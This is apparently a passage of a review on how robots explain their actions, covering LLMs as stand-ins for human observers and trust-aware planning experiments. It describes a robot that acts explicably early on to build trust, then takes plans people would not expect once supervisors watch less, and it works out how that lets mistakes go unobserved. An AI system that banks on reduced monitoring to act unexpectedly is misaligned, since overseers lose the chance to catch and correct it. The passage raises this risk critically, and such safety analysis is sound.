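Some users can't watch the robot. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) studies a robot guide dog for blind and visually impaired people, who may not be able to tell why it is changing course. The robot sends the obstacles it has detected and the next points on its route to a language model, which writes an explanation. Users particularly valued explanations that were informative and complete for their goals. A list based on what a sighted person expects to see would serve these users poorly.

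### Language models as stand-in observers

A robot could also describe its plan to a language model and ask whether a person would find it strange. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, using versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from late 2023. They wrote 20 situations covering explicable, legible, predictable and deliberately ambiguous behaviour, and asked the models whether a human observer would see the behaviour as the type in question.

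GPT-4 did well at first, and people generally agreed with its reasons. The researchers then changed the prompts. In one version, the robot carried a misleading label that the observer couldn't read, and GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four types of behaviour. In another, the observer couldn't see the robot, so the correct answer was "can't say", but GPT-4 got 19 of the 20 situations wrong. It also switched between yes and no when the researchers repeated questions at a setting that makes answers highly random.

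People coped better with the changes, but the researchers tested this in only one situation. Twenty people watched a video of a robot picking up a block and stepping to one side. When the video was too blurred to make out the robot, 75% correctly answered "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that could process images answered in three of four runs that it couldn't see the robot clearly, yet still judged its behaviour legible.

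The researchers also asked 100 people the original questions and compared their answers with an answer key. In the five situations about explicability, only 30% to 60% of people agreed with the key that the plan was inexplicable. In one, a robot tucked in its arm before moving, and 70% of people had no objection. Since explicability depends on what observers expect, this suggests that the key misjudged what many people expect. A model that matched the key perfectly would have made the robot explain actions most people already accepted.

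These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models are much better at such tasks. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested models that reason step by step before answering, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude. They wrote new puzzles using the kinds of changes that had made GPT-3 fail, in case the models had seen the published ones in training. The reasoning models handled changes to the prompts more consistently. The researchers attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, rather than to a new way of reasoning about minds.

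Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, looked inside smaller models solving false-belief puzzles and found components that track when a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components respond to outdated photographs, which involve no beliefs. A supervisor's old map is also an outdated picture of a building, so a robot may not need anything more specialised to spot many of the differences between M_R and M_H.

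Neither study repeated the robot test, and solving puzzles about beliefs isn't the same as predicting how surprised people will be. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared models with people on the same survey experiment. The models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not consistently match their size. This matters for a robot that uses a threshold to decide when to explain itself, because a model could correctly rank the trip to the dishwasher as stranger than a trip to the table and still overestimate how much it would bother anyone.

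Other comparisons give reason to check a model's answers against people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models didn't respond as people did to small changes in wording that altered the meaning. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), a study with 30 people, found signs of bias and a lack of depth in GPT-4o's imitation of participants.

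If a model judged video, the robot would not have to describe its actions in words. In *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and people ranked three sets of videos of a four-legged robot in the same order for naturalness and two other qualities. But *RoboWorM* (2026) found that such models had difficulty judging fine details of movement and whether different camera views agreed. Neither study tested whether an action made sense to an observer. A few dozen people's ratings of the robot's own chores would show how far to trust a model's estimates and where to set the threshold.

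### Explaining less as trust grows

The kitchen robot explains each pair of actions once, on the assumption that the person will remember. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021) consider how a robot should behave over many jobs as its supervisor's trust changes. The robot can follow an explicable plan, its optimal plan or, in the full method, a plan in between. An explicable plan may be one the supervisor expected or one the robot has explained.

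The supervisor's trust has several levels, and at level i they watch the robot with probability ω(i). After an explicable plan, trust rises by one level. After an inexplicable one, it changes as follows:

- It rises with probability 1 − ω(i), because the supervisor wasn't watching and sees only that the robot finished the job.
- It stays the same with probability ω(i) × p, where p is higher for plans closer to what the supervisor expected.
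- It falls with probability ω(i) × (1 − p).

A supervisor who sees an inexplicable plan may also stop the robot, which wastes the work it has done. The robot chooses its plans to limit total effort and wasted work over the long run. It often does best by being explicable at first and using the trust this builds to work more efficiently later.

The researchers tested this with 79 people, mostly computer science and engineering students. In each of ten rounds, participants could watch a simulated robot or earn extra points by labelling pictures. The robot's map differed from theirs, and its task depended on how much they trusted it. This table shows how often people watched at each trust level, estimated from the other groups' data, and which plan the trust-aware robot chose.

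| Trust level | Chance of watching | Cost of explicable plan | Cost of optimal plan | Trust-aware robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 72% | 8 | 6 | explicable |
| Second | 64% | 12 | 6 | explicable |
| Third | 52% | 17 | 8 | optimal |
| Highest | 23% | 500 | 19 | optimal |

By the last round, trust averaged 0.74 out of 1 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with one that chose between the plans at random, and 0.39 with one that always took the optimal plan. The trust-aware robot's lead over each of the other two was significant. Trust rose faster with a robot that was always explicable, but not significantly.

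The trust-aware robot's total cost, including the time people spent watching, averaged 156, compared with 3,170 for the always-explicable robot. Most of this difference comes from the fourth task, where the explicable plan cost 500. In the other three tasks together, explicable plans cost 37 and optimal plans 20, so explicable plans cost nearly twice as much, far below the roughly 20-fold difference in the averages.

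The method also assumes that the robot knows how much its supervisor trusts it. Participants answered four questions after each round, but few people would tolerate doing that after every household chore. The researchers suggest that later versions could infer trust indirectly. They leave open whether an explained plan builds as much trust as one that people expected.

### When the trusted robot is wrong

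The trust-aware robot gains efficiency partly because people stop watching it. This was harmless in the experiment, where both of the robot's plans worked on its own map. The scoring also discouraged watching. Someone who would stop the robot only when it was going to fail had to expect failure in more than 40% of rounds for watching to raise their expected score.

In a real home, some of the robot's beliefs will be false. Suppose it makes a mistake in 5% of its jobs. Based on the probabilities in the table, it would make an unobserved mistake in 1.4% of jobs at the lowest level of trust and in 3.8% at the highest, almost three times as many, because people watch it less when they trust it more.

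Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They suggest that a robot should allow for the chance that its model is wrong and attach a large penalty to failing while unobserved, which would give it a reason not to encourage complete trust. Their study couldn't show how people respond to such failures. The analysis also excluded anyone who had watched three rounds or fewer, and this group may have included the people most willing to leave a robot unchecked.

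Explanations can help people catch a robot's mistakes if they state the belief behind an action. If the kitchen robot says that the dishwasher is closed, a person who can see that it is open knows that something is wrong. "I am clearing away the cups" would not reveal the mistake. But under the list rule, the robot gives this explanation only the first time. If its door sensor fails a month later, it will drive to the open dishwasher without explaining why, and its owner may assume it has a good reason. The robot could reduce this risk by repeating an explanation whenever it is less sure of the belief behind the action, even if the action has become familiar.
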